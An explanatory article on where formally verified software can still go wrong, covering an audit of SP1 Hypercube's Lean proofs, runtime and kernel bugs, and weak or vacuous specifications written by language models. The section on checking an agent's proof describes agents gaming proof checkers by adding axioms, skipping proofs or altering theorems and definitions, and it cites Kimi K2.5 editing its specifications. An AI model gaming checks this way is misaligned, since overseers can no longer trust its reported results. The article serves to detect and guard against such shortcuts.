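Both appear in a project to verify SP1 Hypercube, a system from Succinct Labs that runs a RISC-V program and produces a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly. In October 2025, Succinct and the security firm Nethermind announced that they had verified the system's entire core in Lean, covering 62 processor instructions. The following May, Gunton (2026) published the Ethereum Foundation's audit of that work in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*.

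SP1 records each instruction it executes as a row of numbers, which must satisfy certain equations. In outline, the theorem for addition is:

```
if the row satisfies SP1's equations for ADD,
   the row is a real instruction and not padding, and
   the row matches the state of the machine beforehand,
then SP1 and the official RISC-V model reach the same next state
```

The proof covers a single step. To conclude that a whole program runs correctly, we also have to know that SP1 links the steps properly and keeps its memory consistent. The announcement listed both as assumptions.

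The proofs use four axioms, and Gunton finds most of them reasonable. Two state that a memory check always succeeds. This is true of SP1, but it had to be assumed because the check contains a loop that Lean could not evaluate within its limits. Another states that an optional memory-protection feature is off. With the feature on, SP1's equations would no longer force every instruction to come from the loaded program, so the theorems do not apply to that mode.

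The audit found complete and correct proofs for 51 of the 62 instructions.

| Instructions | Claimed | Complete and correct | Problems with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | 41 | 40 | One theorem has contradictory assumptions |
| Jumps, branches and similar | 10 | 7 | Two have no theorem; one theorem excludes valid inputs |
| Loads and stores | 11 | 4 | Six theorems depend on skipped proofs; one instruction has no theorem |

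Because of a copying error, the contradictory theorem requires the same number in the row to be both 0 and 1. No row can meet that condition, so the theorem would hold whatever SP1 did. Four of the six unfinished load theorems also wrongly compare instructions that load two or four bytes with the official definition for loading one byte.

The theorem that excludes valid inputs is about JALR, the jump instruction from Fang and Xiong's interpreter. SP1 added the offset but did not clear the last bit of the sum. If the sum is 1001, the correct target is 1000, but SP1 kept 1001, which failed SP1's check that the target is a multiple of 4. The theorem assumed that the sum was already a multiple of 4, so it excluded every input on which SP1 was wrong.

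The official RISC-V test suite exposed the error. The error could crash SP1 on a valid program but could not make it certify a false result, and Succinct fixed it after the report. Alex Hicks then had an AI agent list the goal and assumptions of every theorem and judge whether they were reasonable. The audit found the contradictory theorem and the wrong byte counts this way.

Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including a marker for skipped proofs. It would have flagged the six load theorems, but not JALR or the contradictory theorem. The assumptions in those two are part of the theorem statements, so someone has to read them.

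Documentation can also overstate what a project has proved. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports three bugs in libcrux, Cryspen's verified cryptography library. Two were in a mathematical specification, and one was in a proof that Cryspen's documentation described as complete. Cryspen had just written that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. The two firms were quarrelling publicly by then, so Symbolic Software's account is not neutral.

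### From source code to the prover

If a project translates its code into the prover's language and the translation is wrong, a valid theorem describes a different program from the one that runs. This is a practical risk, since Hax, the Rust translator, has known errors.

A correct translation can also go out of date. Gunton notes that the SP1 proofs do not record which version of SP1 the equations came from, so a reader can't tell which version the theorems are about. He recommends recording the versions of both the code and the official RISC-V model, and repeating the translation and the proofs whenever the code changes. Testing also helps. For example, Andrews and Zhang ran the original CPython and their Lean copy on the same inputs.

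Lean also translates what its users write into the simpler language that the kernel reads. A bug in this translation could lead the kernel to check a valid proof of something other than the intended statement, as Gunton points out. Such a bug can't, however, produce a proof of `False`.

### The runtime beneath a verified program

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog kirancodes, describes how fuzzing found the two bugs in lean-zip. The blogger first removed all the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not assume the code was free of bugs and give up early. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, along with tools that detect memory errors.

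One bug was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory for every Lean program. When a program requests an array, the runtime adds a few bytes to the requested size for a header. If that size was close to the largest number the processor can represent, the sum wrapped around to a small number. The runtime then reserved a tiny block of memory, and the program could write far beyond its end. Every version of Lean up to that point had the bug.

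The other bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, about which nobody had proved anything. A ZIP file with a false size in its header could crash the program.

A runtime bug can also affect the prover. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports a bug in the function that extracts substrings, which made Lean display check marks next to a nonsensical proof even though the kernel was sound. Such cases are a good reason to recheck important proofs with a kernel that does not use Lean's runtime, such as nanoda or con-ron.

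### The model of the machine

Proofs about machine code, such as those from Anthropic and Theorem, are only as reliable as their models of the processor and operating system. Even official models can be wrong, as shown by the bug found in the RISC-V model during the xv6 proof.

A correct model may still have the wrong settings. SP1's theorems about loads and stores assume seven facts about the machine, including that memory fills the entire 64-bit address space. These assumptions describe how SP1 runs, but nobody derived them from its equations.

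The usual check is a conformance test. The official RISC-V tests contain expected results computed from the model, so if a processor gives a different result, either the processor or the model has a fault. Like other testing, this can miss differences that appear only on rare inputs.

### Checks before accepting an agent's proof

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead. Human authors are nearly always honest in this sense. An agent that must keep trying until the checker accepts may behave like a malicious author without intending to deceive, because it can complete the task by exploiting a loophole instead of finding a proof.

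Repeated attempts increase this risk. Suppose a theorem is false and each attempt to prove it has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of passing through some loophole. A person who tries ten times has about a 0.1% chance of a false success, while an agent system that tries 10,000 times has a 63% chance.

Training may teach models to look for loopholes, and *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* is a public wager on whether it will. The bettor who expects this argues that AI companies have strong financial reasons to train models on theorem proving, where a machine can score every answer, and that such training consistently produces models that cheat. This is a prediction, but Kimi K2.5's edits to its theorems and specifications are some evidence for it.

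For this reason, Zhou and colleagues ignore an agent's final message when they score RAIN and other agents, and accept a proof only if it passes four checks. Without these checks, an agent working on the list theorem `length (rev l) = length l` could take several shortcuts.

| Check | Shortcut it blocks |
|---|---|
| Rocq accepts the whole project | Reporting success without a valid proof |
| The theorem's statement is the same as before | Proving `length l = length l` instead |
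| The file contains no command that skips a proof | Ending the proof with `Admitted` |
| The project contains no new axioms | Declaring the theorem itself as an axiom |

If the agent can also edit definitions, it can make the theorem trivial without changing its statement, for example by changing `rev` to return its input. Comparing statements would not detect this. RAIN's editing tool replaces only the proof, but a general coding agent can usually change any file, so the definitions need the same protection as the statement.

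Lean has a tool called Comparator for this purpose. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package directory, one trusted file states the theorem, a separate file contains the agent's proof, and a list names the axioms the proof may use. Comparator can also run nanoda, a second kernel. The kernel bug of July 2026 got past Comparator, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), so running an up-to-date second kernel is worthwhile when an AI wrote the proof.

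### Buzzard's four questions

In November 2026, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote a guide for people who read that a theorem "was checked in Lean". The occasion was OpenAI's release of hundreds of AI-generated mathematics papers, many with Lean code. In Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), he rejects both the view that such code settles the matter and the view that it tells us little. Readers should first ask four questions:

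1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

RAIN's checks address questions 2 and 3, and extra kernels address question 4, but neither can answer question 1. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, got six kernels to accept a deliberately misleading version of a well-known conjecture. Buzzard counts about 38 OpenAI results, out of the 290 with Lean code, whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader could easily assume so.

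Even compiling the code can be hard. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* checks the 26 AI-written Lean files behind the site's own claims. Six kernels accepted every file, and none contained a skipped proof or an added axiom. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. Because Lean's own library had changed, eight theorems now depended on a standard axiom that the site said they avoided. Thirteen statements on the site went beyond what the files proved. Most of the substantive errors were in the English descriptions, though AI agents did the reading and one site is a small sample.

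### Compared with unverified code

In 105 million runs, fuzzing found no memory errors in lean-zip's verified code. This is partly because Lean prevents most such errors even in programs without theorems. CompCert, the verified C compiler, allows a cleaner comparison because only part of it had proofs. According to kirancodes, researchers who tested it with random programs in 2011 found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimization passes.

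Unverified programs also depend on a compiler, a runtime and a processor, so these risks in the trusted base are not specific to verification. Verification adds the risk that a bad kernel, a false axiom or a faulty translation makes the proof worthless, which leaves the user with ordinary unverified code. That code may still be correct. SP1 turned out to correctly implement the instruction whose theorem was contradictory, and a real proof was easy once someone had fixed the typing error.

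An auditor with limited time should start with the assumptions, because kernel bugs are probably not the main danger for a project that runs several current kernels. Kernel bugs attract the most attention because a single one can undermine every theorem. But none of the 11 gaps in the SP1 proofs involved Lean's kernel, and a careful reader could have found all of them in the theorem files.

Too much confidence in proofs could do more harm than any of these flaws. Gunton warns that many technical people regard formal verification as the final tool that makes testing and code review unnecessary. But a standard test suite caught the JALR error, which the theorem's assumptions had excluded. A team that gave up such tests because it had proofs could therefore end up with worse software than a team with no proofs.

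## Proofs of wrong or incomplete specifications

A program with a checked proof can still be wrong if its specification does not match what its author meant, even when the rest of the trusted base is sound. Rechecking the proof will never reveal the mismatch.

### Weak, strong and vacuous specifications

Let S(x, y) mean that the specification allows output y for input x, and let I(x, y) mean that y is an output the user would accept for x. A specification can fail in two directions:

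```
too weak:    for some x and y, S(x, y) is true and I(x, y) is false
too strong:  for some x and y, I(x, y) is true and S(x, y) is false
```

A specification that is too weak is more dangerous than one that is too strong, because it can allow a valid proof of a wrong program. If a specification is too strong but not too weak, every program that meets it is still acceptable, but effort may be wasted when the checker rejects a good program or the prover looks for a proof that doesn't exist. Some specifications are both too weak and too strong. For example, one that requires 5 where the right answer is 4 allows a wrong output and forbids the right one.

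Most specifications have a precondition P and a postcondition Q, and the program has to satisfy Q only when P holds:

S(x, y) = P(x) ⟹ Q(x, y)

An implication is true whenever its left side is false. If no input can satisfy P, the specification is vacuous, meaning that it allows every output and every program can be proved to meet it. The SP1 theorem that required one number to be both 0 and 1 was vacuous in this way. A precondition that is too strict also weakens the specification, because the specification places no requirements on the program for inputs that the precondition excludes.

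In a larger verified program, whoever calls a function must prove its precondition, so people discover an impossible precondition when they try to use the function. A function verified on its own has no callers, so this check doesn't happen.

*DafnyCert* (2026) treats a specification as weak if programs that behave differently can all satisfy it. This test is easier to apply than one that refers to the user's intent, which exists only in the user's head. But it also flags specifications that allow different behaviors on purpose. For example, a route planner that may return any of several equally short routes would count as weakly specified.

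### Sorting [3,1,2]

Suppose a user asks for a function that sorts a list of natural numbers. The table shows three attempts at a specification and which outputs each allows for the input [3,1,2].

| Specification | Allowed outputs | A program that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| The output is sorted | [], [7], [0,0,0], [1,2,3] and infinitely many others | Always return the empty list |
| The output is sorted and as long as the input | [0,0,0], [1,2,3], [5,5,9] and infinitely many others | Replace every element with 0 |
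| The output is sorted and a rearrangement of the input | [1,2,3] | Insertion sort |

In Rocq, in outline, the three programs are:

```
empty l        = nil

zeros nil      = nil
zeros (h :: t) = 0 :: zeros t

sort nil       = nil
sort (h :: t)  = insert h (sort t)
```

Here `insert` puts a number in front of the first element that is at least as large. The theorems, with `/\` for "and", are:

```
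forall l, sorted (empty l)
forall l, sorted (zeros l) /\ length (zeros l) = length l
forall l, sorted (sort l)  /\ permutation l (sort l)
```

All three are true, and the kernel accepts a proof of each without checking whether the statement matches the user's request. The first takes a couple of tactics, because `empty l` computes to `nil` and the empty list counts as sorted. The second is a short induction. Each step puts one more 0 in front of a list of zeros, which keeps it sorted and adds one to both lengths. The third needs two lemmas, one showing that inserting a number into a sorted list leaves it sorted and the other that inserting only rearranges the elements.

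Even the third specification does not limit the running time. Insertion sort makes at most 190 comparisons to sort 20 numbers. A program that tries every ordering until it finds a sorted one also satisfies the specification, but it may have to try 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings.

Small changes can also make the conditions in a sorting specification too strong. If it requires each element of the output to be strictly larger than the one before, no program can meet it for [2,1,2], which contains 2 twice. If it adds the precondition that the input is already sorted, a function that returns its input unchanged satisfies it, and [3,1,2] is no longer covered. If the precondition is that the list has fewer than zero elements, every function satisfies the specification, because no such list exists.

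Better retrieval doesn't solve these problems. For the theorem about `zeros`, a good retriever would find a library lemma about the length of a list of identical elements, and the model would finish the proof sooner, but the proof would still be about a function that destroys its input. The retriever's query comes from the proof state, which contains nothing about rearrangements, so lemmas about them would rank low. An agent that reads the project's files might find a proper sorting theorem and question why this one is shorter, but nothing in the loop prompts it to look. On CLEVER, Claude likewise verified programs against most of the references that were too weak.

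### Properties beyond inputs and outputs

The relation S(x, y) covers only results, so some requirements need a different kind of theorem. Secrecy is one. Suppose a function compares a guess with a password one character at a time and stops at the first difference. It always gives the right answer, but an attacker who measures how long it takes can learn how many characters were right. A usual way to rule this out is to compare two runs with the same public input *p* and different secrets *k₁* and *k₂*:

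trace(*p*, *k₁*) = trace(*p*, *k₂*)

The trace lists the branches the program takes and the memory addresses it accesses. No statement about a single input-output pair can express this condition.

Language models wrote all of the cryptography library Verified Garbage (2026), which comes with two kinds of proof in Lean. One shows that each assembly routine computes what its specification defines, and the other shows that it runs in constant time. Constant-time proofs have to cover compiled code or assembly. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, warns that an optimizing compiler can turn source code written to run in constant time into code that branches. Bhargavan, chief research scientist at Cryspen, acknowledges that the company does not prove the compiled version of libcrux free of timing leaks.

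Concurrency can break a function that is correct on its own. Suppose an account holds 100 and two programs each try to withdraw 80. Each checks that the balance is large enough and then subtracts. If both check before either subtracts, the account ends at −60. A theorem that the balance never falls below zero can still be valid if it covers only one withdrawal at a time.

Specifications also rest on assumptions about the world outside the program. A database that orders changes by the clock may have a proof that it always keeps the latest change, but the proof assumes that the clock never goes backwards. That assumption can fail because computers regularly adjust their clocks. Distributed systems rely on many such assumptions. *DafnyCert* cites a study of three formally verified distributed systems, which found faults in their specifications and concluded that specifications need testing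 too.

### Verified specifications that require very little

Some verified programs have no postcondition. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an existing method in which a model writes a Dafny program and a compiler translates it into Python. They sampled Claude Opus 4.7 ten times on each of 164 short exercises. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those accepted had no `ensures` clause, so Dafny had checked properties such as termination but not whether the programs return the right answer.

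This happened mostly because the prompt's example gave the expected results as run-time checks, which Dafny assumes without proving, and the model followed the example. The 99.1% figure is accurate as a measure of what Dafny accepted, but a reader could easily mistake it for the share of programs proved to work as intended.

A postcondition can also be too weak to require the correct result. Vempaty and colleagues found this in an early version of their own system, which writes a separate specification file for each part of a program. In one case, the file defined the correct result, but the code's postcondition required only that the result be at least 0, so a program that always returned 0 passed. About 27% of the parts that Dafny had accepted made no reference to the definitions in their specification file. Some of these may still have had a good postcondition written out in full, so 27%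 is not the share of bad specifications.

Misu, Ma and Lopes (2026), in *VeriAct*, measured how much verified specifications actually require. They gave six language models existing Java methods and asked for preconditions and postconditions, using 11 different prompts. One model produced this for a method that swaps upper and lower case and leaves other characters alone:

```
requires c >= 'A' && c <= 'z'
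ensures  (c >= 'a' && c <= 'z') ==> (result >= 'A' && result <= 'Z')
```

The verifier accepted the method. For the input `b`, the specification allows any capital letter, so `Q` satisfies it as well as `B` does, and for the input `B` it allows any output. The precondition excludes digits, although the method handles them correctly.

To detect such faults automatically, Misu and colleagues ran the original method to get correct input-output pairs, then altered the outputs. A good specification should accept the correct pairs and reject the altered ones. They counted a postcondition as adequate if it passed at least three quarters of both kinds of check. They tested 14,934 verified specifications this way, including those from two older tools.

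| Result | Share of verified specifications |
|---|---|
| No postcondition | 22.7% |
| Allows most correct outputs | 65.2% |
| Forbids most wrong outputs | 40.1% |
| Adequate (both of the above) | 35.6% |

The automatic measure is rough, since two experienced Java programmers judged 100 of the specifications and agreed with the automatic verdicts on only 67. Several of the models are also old, but the gap between verified and adequate specifications remains with a recent agent. Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol produced verified specifications for 74% of 120 tasks from the harder of the two benchmarks, and adequate ones for 25%. On the easier benchmark, the figures were 88% and 60%.

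Houdini, one of the older tools, shows that verification rates can mislead. It starts with a large set of candidate conditions and deletes those that the verifier refutes. This gave it the highest verification rate, 94.2% on the easier benchmark. But a verifier assumes preconditions hold and never refutes them, so Houdini kept preconditions that contradicted one another. In 90.7% of its verified specifications with a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input.

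Models also make subtler mistakes when they work from a written problem. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes a task that requires pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1. GPT-5.3 Codex wrote a specification that required only that the two numbers not both be even, which allows (3,6). For another task, the model's specification checked that a rectangle was possible but not that it was the best one. For a third task, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a complicated specification that ruled out correct solutions.

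The correctness of a model's specification can vary between attempts at the same task. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), different attempts at one task by Claude Opus 4.5 produced postconditions that were too weak, too strong or correct, and Dafny verified the code against all of them.

### Specifications that copy the code's mistakes

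Misu and colleagues' experiment used only correct code. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (October 2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues tested what happens when the code may be wrong. They took 500 programming contest problems, each with a written description and submitted solutions. For each problem, they chose one correct program and up to two that had given wrong answers, for a total of 500 correct and 903 faulty programs, all in C.

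A model received the description and one program, without being told whether the program was correct. It wrote a specification in ACSL, a specification language for C, and the verifier Frama-C checked the program against that specification. If the specification matches the description, a correct program should pass and a faulty one should fail.

A faulty program can also fail for the wrong reason, so Wang and colleagues turned the specifications into run-time checks and ran each faulty program on up to 40 tests, favouring tests it was known to fail. They used the results to sort the specifications:

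| Label | Does the faulty program pass? | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | No | The specification matches the description and exposes the bug |
| Wrong | No | The specification does not match the description |
| Weak | Yes | The specification requires too little to exclude the bug |
| Misled | Yes | The specification follows the faulty code |

A fifth label covered specifications that the method could not classify. The results for the three models were:

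| Model | Correct programs that passed (of 500) | Faulty programs that passed (of 903) | Misled / weak | Faulty programs with a correct specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 | 83 | 48 / 35 | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 126 | 33 | 27 / 6 | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 | 69 | 36 / 33 | 24.3% |

With GPT-5.4-mini, more faulty programs passed than correct ones, whereas about four in five of the programs that passed with GPT-5.5's specifications were correct. These proportions depend on the mix of programs, nearly two thirds of which were faulty. But even GPT-5.5 gave only about a quarter of the faulty programs a specification that was well formed and matched the description.

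Across the three models, misled specifications account for 111 of the 185 false acceptances (60%). The automatic labels agree only moderately with human ones, but when people classified a sample of 150 specifications, they also found more misled ones (48) than weak ones (27).

The models probably based their specifications on the code because this made them easier to write and prove. In one problem, the first diamond is a single cell, and each later diamond adds every cell that shares a side with the previous one. A correct program computes the number of cells in the nth diamond as 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only this program, it copied the formula into the postcondition, and the proof was immediate. When it was also given the description, it defined the number step by step, as the description does. That specification was arguably more faithful, but Frama-C could not prove that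 the formula agrees with the step-by-step definition.

Suppose a programmer had written 2n(n + 1) + 1 by mistake, which gives 5 cells for the first diamond. A specification copied from the code would contain the same formula and pass just as easily. The step-by-step version would fail, as it should, but it also fails for the correct program, so the user can learn very little from the failure.

The totals for the 500 correct programs show the same pattern. Specifications passed 22.7% of the time when the models saw only the code, 18.5% when they saw the code and the description, and 9.3% when they saw the description and the function's name and types but not its code. Selecting specifications by whether they pass will therefore tend to favor those that follow the code.

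A proof loop can add to this pressure. If the code and the specification disagree, the checker reports the disagreement but not which one is wrong, and changing the specification is often the easiest way to remove the error. Wang and colleagues tried up to three rounds of repair, stopping early if a model judged the specification good enough. Repair helped the two weaker models, raising the number of faulty programs with a correct specification from 220 to 291 and from 204 to 257. For GPT-5.5, the number peaked after the first round and then fell to 251, below the 256 without repair, which suggests that later rounds can make a correct specification wrong.

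These figures probably understate what current models can do. Wang and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning mode. In addition, 303 of GPT-5.5's 727 well-formed specifications were too complex to classify, and some of those may be correct. On the other hand, contest problems are stated much more precisely than most requests for software.

Wang and colleagues also tried HoarePrompt, in which a model reasons about the program in ordinary English and then judges whether it is correct. On 557 of the programs, GPT-5.5 accepted 87.5% of the correct ones and 6.4% of the faulty ones this way. It seems to have understood most of the problems well enough to spot a wrong program, so misunderstanding the description was probably not the main difficulty. However, it could not reliably express that understanding as a specification that Frama-C could prove.

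### When one model writes both code and specification

When a model writes both the program and the specification, it can put the same misreading of the request into both, even without faulty code to copy. Suppose a request can be misread in one way, and a model misreads it 10% of the time. If two authors with that error rate independently write the code and the specification, both read the request correctly 81% of the time and both misread it 1% of the time. In the remaining 18%, the code and specification disagree and the proof fails. Of the programs that pass, 1 in 82 is wrong. If the code and specification come from a single reading, the proof can't catch the misreading, and 1 in 10 of the programs that pass is wrong.

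Separate agents for the two jobs aren't independent if they run on the same model, because they have the same training and read the same ambiguous sentence. Vempaty and colleagues' system has one agent for specifications, another for code and a third for proofs, all using Claude Opus 4.7. Its final version accepts a program only if the postcondition refers to the separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of the verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems and 14.8% on another. Vempaty and colleagues caution that a failed test doesn't prove the specification was at fault, since the test or the translation into Rust could be wrong. But a specification that missed the requirement is the most likely explanation for many of these failures.

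Tests can contain the same misreading too. This could have happened with the processor interpreter, because one model wrote its code, specification and tests. Paltenghi and Chandra (2026) avoid one form of this problem in *AfterVibe*. Their system recovers an English specification from a programmer's conversation with a coding agent, then checks it against conditions taken from the conversation and the code. Taking the conditions from the specification would make the check circular, because they would agree with any mistakes it contained.

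### The dispute over ML-KEM

People make mistakes in handwritten specifications too. ML-KEM is a standard method for two computers to agree on a secret key, designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Cryspen's libcrux implements it in Rust, with a specification and proofs in the verification language F*. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* reported three bugs in libcrux. Two were in this specification, which computed something different from the standard.

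One error was in decompression, which turns a *d*-bit number *y* back into a larger one by rounding 3329 · *y* / 2ᵈ to the nearest whole number. To round a division by N, a program adds N/2 and then drops the remainder. Here N is 2ᵈ:

```
standard:       (3329 · y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d
specification:  (3329 · y + 1664) / 2^d
```

The constant 1664 is right for compression, which divides by 3329. Someone had apparently copied it from the definition just above.

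| d | y | Standard | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1665 | 2496 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 104 |
| 4 | 1 | 208 | 312 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The two formulas disagree on every input for four of the five values of *d* that ML-KEM uses. For *d* = 11, they agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs, including 0, so Symbolic Software slightly overstates the error when it writes that they disagree on every input for all five values. The specification is still clearly wrong. It requires one particular output, which is usually incorrect, so it is both too weak and too strong.

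The second error was in encryption. ML-KEM converts polynomials into a form that is faster to multiply, then converts the product back before adding anything to it. The specification omitted the conversion back in one of the two places that need it, so it added values in different forms.

The Rust code was correct in both cases, so an attempt to prove that it met the specification would have failed and exposed the error. According to Symbolic Software, nobody tried, because the project's build settings made F* accept the relevant module without checking its proofs. Cryspen's documentation nevertheless listed the module as verified. The errors dated from the first version of the specification, 18 months earlier. The same kind of setting hid the third bug, a lemma in another module stating that numbers between 0 and 4095 fit into a single bit.

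Bhargavan's statement appeared on the same day and responds to earlier criticism, so it does not address these findings. Bhargavan mainly argues that a proof covers only the modules and properties that a project has verified. He writes that not all of libcrux is verified, that the repository documents what is proved, and that the library is young and not yet in full release. The bugs known by then were in unverified code, and users still need testing and review. He also writes that every change must pass verification of all the code before Cryspen accepts it. This is hard to reconcile with Symbolic Software's account of the build settings, which quotes the relevant files.

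A follow-up post by Symbolic Software (2026) reported an error in the proofs for ML-DSA, a digital signature standard. The proofs relied on an axiom that misdescribed certain processor instructions. This wrong assumption about the environment undermines every theorem that depends on it. The post also reported two errors in the running code, which Cryspen fixed in March.

The critic's own count of flaws partly supports Bhargavan. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), the academic paper from Symbolic Software, lists 13 flaws in Cryspen's libraries. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the Signal messenger. The other four were in specifications and proofs. Verification seems to have kept bugs out of the code it covered, but the specifications had received less scrutiny than the code.

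Bhargavan's statement gives a rough idea of how often experts get specifications wrong. HACL\*, an older library by some of the same people, has about 245,000 lines of verified source code and has been in use for nine years. Its developers have twice found that a specification was wrong and had to change both the code and the proofs.

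## Ways to check a specification against what was meant

People can compare a specification with other evidence of what someone meant, but nobody can prove that it matches what they meant. The table lists seven ways to make this comparison.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run it on examples | Inputs with right and wrong outputs | Examples that it judges wrongly | Cases nobody included |
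| Try broken programs | Altered copies of a correct program | Altered copies that still meet it | Kinds of error nobody planted |
| Compare it with a reference | A specification that someone trusts | A proof that the two are equivalent, or no answer | Mistakes in the reference |
| Prove consequences | Facts that ought to follow from it | A proof, or a goal that gets stuck | Contradictions, and facts nobody thought of |
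| Trace its clauses | A list of requirements | Requirements without a working clause | Requirements missing from the list |
| Get a second version | The same request, given to another agent | Cases where the two versions disagree | Misreadings that both agents share |
| Have a person read it | The specification and a reader | Objections | Whatever the reader overlooks |

### Errors that no general check reveals

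A fuzzer can find crashes without being told what a program is for, because a crash is a fault in almost any program. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) separates universal properties, such as not crashing, from properties specific to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". A tool can test for double voting only after someone states that rule.

In *Finding Bugs*, matklad (2026) recommends writing a slow, simple version of an algorithm to serve as an oracle, the testers' term for a source of right answers. One programmer's fuzzer missed a bug in Rust's `regex` library, which searches text for patterns, because it had no oracle. The pattern `.abb|b` stands for either any character followed by `abb`, or a single `b`. The first match in the text `zabb` is the whole text, but an older version of the library returned only `b`, without crashing. A fuzzer that matklad wrote found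 this bug and one more, though matklad already knew about the first.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with a program's implicit rules. Such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. The researchers tested four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest methods worked best. The model has to infer the unwritten rules, and a more elaborate procedure apparently doesn't make that easier.

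A specification has to list every rule, which is much more than noticing that one has been broken. A written rule can also help a model find bugs. Category Labs' model found the bug in the reserve check only after it received a formal specification.

### Running the specification on examples

Suppose a bank wants a function that moves an amount `n` from account `s` to account `r`. In this specification, `bal` is an account's balance before the transfer and `bal'` is its balance afterwards:

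```
requires  0 ≤ n ≤ bal(s)
ensures   bal'(r) = bal(r) + n
```

The specification requires the receiver to get the money but doesn't require the sender to lose it. To test it, suppose Ann has 100, Bob has 20 and Cy has 50, and Ann sends Bob 30.

| Balances afterwards (Ann, Bob, Cy) | Right or wrong? | Does the specification accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| 70, 50, 50 | Right | Yes |
| 70, 20, 50 | Wrong | No |
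| 100, 50, 50 | Wrong | Yes |

The mistake shows up only when someone tries a wrong result in which Ann keeps her money. A test needs both right and wrong results, because right results can reveal that a specification is too strong and wrong ones can reveal that it is too weak.

*Verus-SpecGym* checks specifications against examples for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. A Verus specification is a logical formula, so it can't always be run like a program. The system therefore first uses Verus to try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects each example. If neither proof succeeds, the system translates the specification into an ordinary Rust function and runs that.

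Most of the wrong outputs come from a Codeforces custom in which competitors try to break each other's accepted programs with difficult inputs. The specification should reject any wrong answer a program gives. GPT-5.3 Codex's specifications passed on 76.6% of the problems when the tests included only valid inputs and right outputs, but on only 57.8% when they also included invalid inputs and wrong outputs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 82.4% to 77.8%. Other models have since overtaken both, so the gap between the two kinds of test is now more informative than the scores.

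In the same study, GPT-5.3 Codex reviewed 191 of its own specifications that had failed at least one example, and it approved 49 of them (26%). Running the examples is therefore the safer check when good ones are available. However, this test can't show whether the model would catch errors that the examples miss, because it included only specifications that had already failed one. A model may also be more likely to approve its own mistakes than those of others.

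Misunderstanding the problem was probably not the main reason for the wrong specifications. The researchers also asked GPT-5.3 Codex for ordinary Python programs for 187 of the problems it had specified wrongly, and it solved 153.

The examples should test the precondition separately. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a simple request to take an integer *x* and return any larger integer *y*. For each of the inputs −1, 0 and 1, the right outputs were *x* + 1 and *x* + 2, and the wrong ones were *x* and *x* − 1.

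| Precondition | Postcondition | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Valid inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | y > x | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| None | y ≥ x | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| None | y = x + 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| x > 0 | y > x | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Impossible to meet | y > x | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The specification with an impossible precondition allows any program, yet it gets perfect scores for its outputs. Nair and colleagues wrote these specifications themselves, so the table doesn't show how often the mistake occurs. The mistake does occur in practice, since most of Houdini's verified specifications had a precondition that excluded every valid input.

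A failed test doesn't always mean the specification is wrong. In their main experiment, Nair and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write specifications for VERINA's 189 tasks in four different setups. The evaluation recorded 469 failures, but in 357 of them the testing software had gone wrong, and the other 112 gave too little evidence to confirm an error. One specification, for removing duplicates from a list and sorting it, rules out [2,2,5] as an answer for [5,2,2,5] but scored zero because Lean couldn't evaluate the formula automatically.

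### Trying broken programs

One can also alter a correct program, instead of choosing wrong outputs by hand, and check whether the altered copies, called mutants, still meet the specification. The specification is too weak if a prover can show that a harmful mutant meets it. The last column of the table adds a clause for the sender, `bal'(s) = bal(s) − n`.

| Mutant | Balances afterwards (Ann, Bob, Cy) | Original specification | With the debit clause |
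|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't debit Ann | 100, 50, 50 | Passes | Fails |
| Debits Ann twice | 40, 50, 50 | Passes | Fails |
| Doesn't credit Bob | 70, 20, 50 | Fails | Fails |
| Sends the money the wrong way | 130, −10, 50 | Fails | Fails |
| Also takes 5 from Cy | 70, 50, 45 | Passes | Passes |

Three of the five mutants pass at first. Two of them get only Ann's balance wrong, which points to the missing debit clause. The other charges Cy, and excluding it takes a third clause that requires all other accounts to stay the same.

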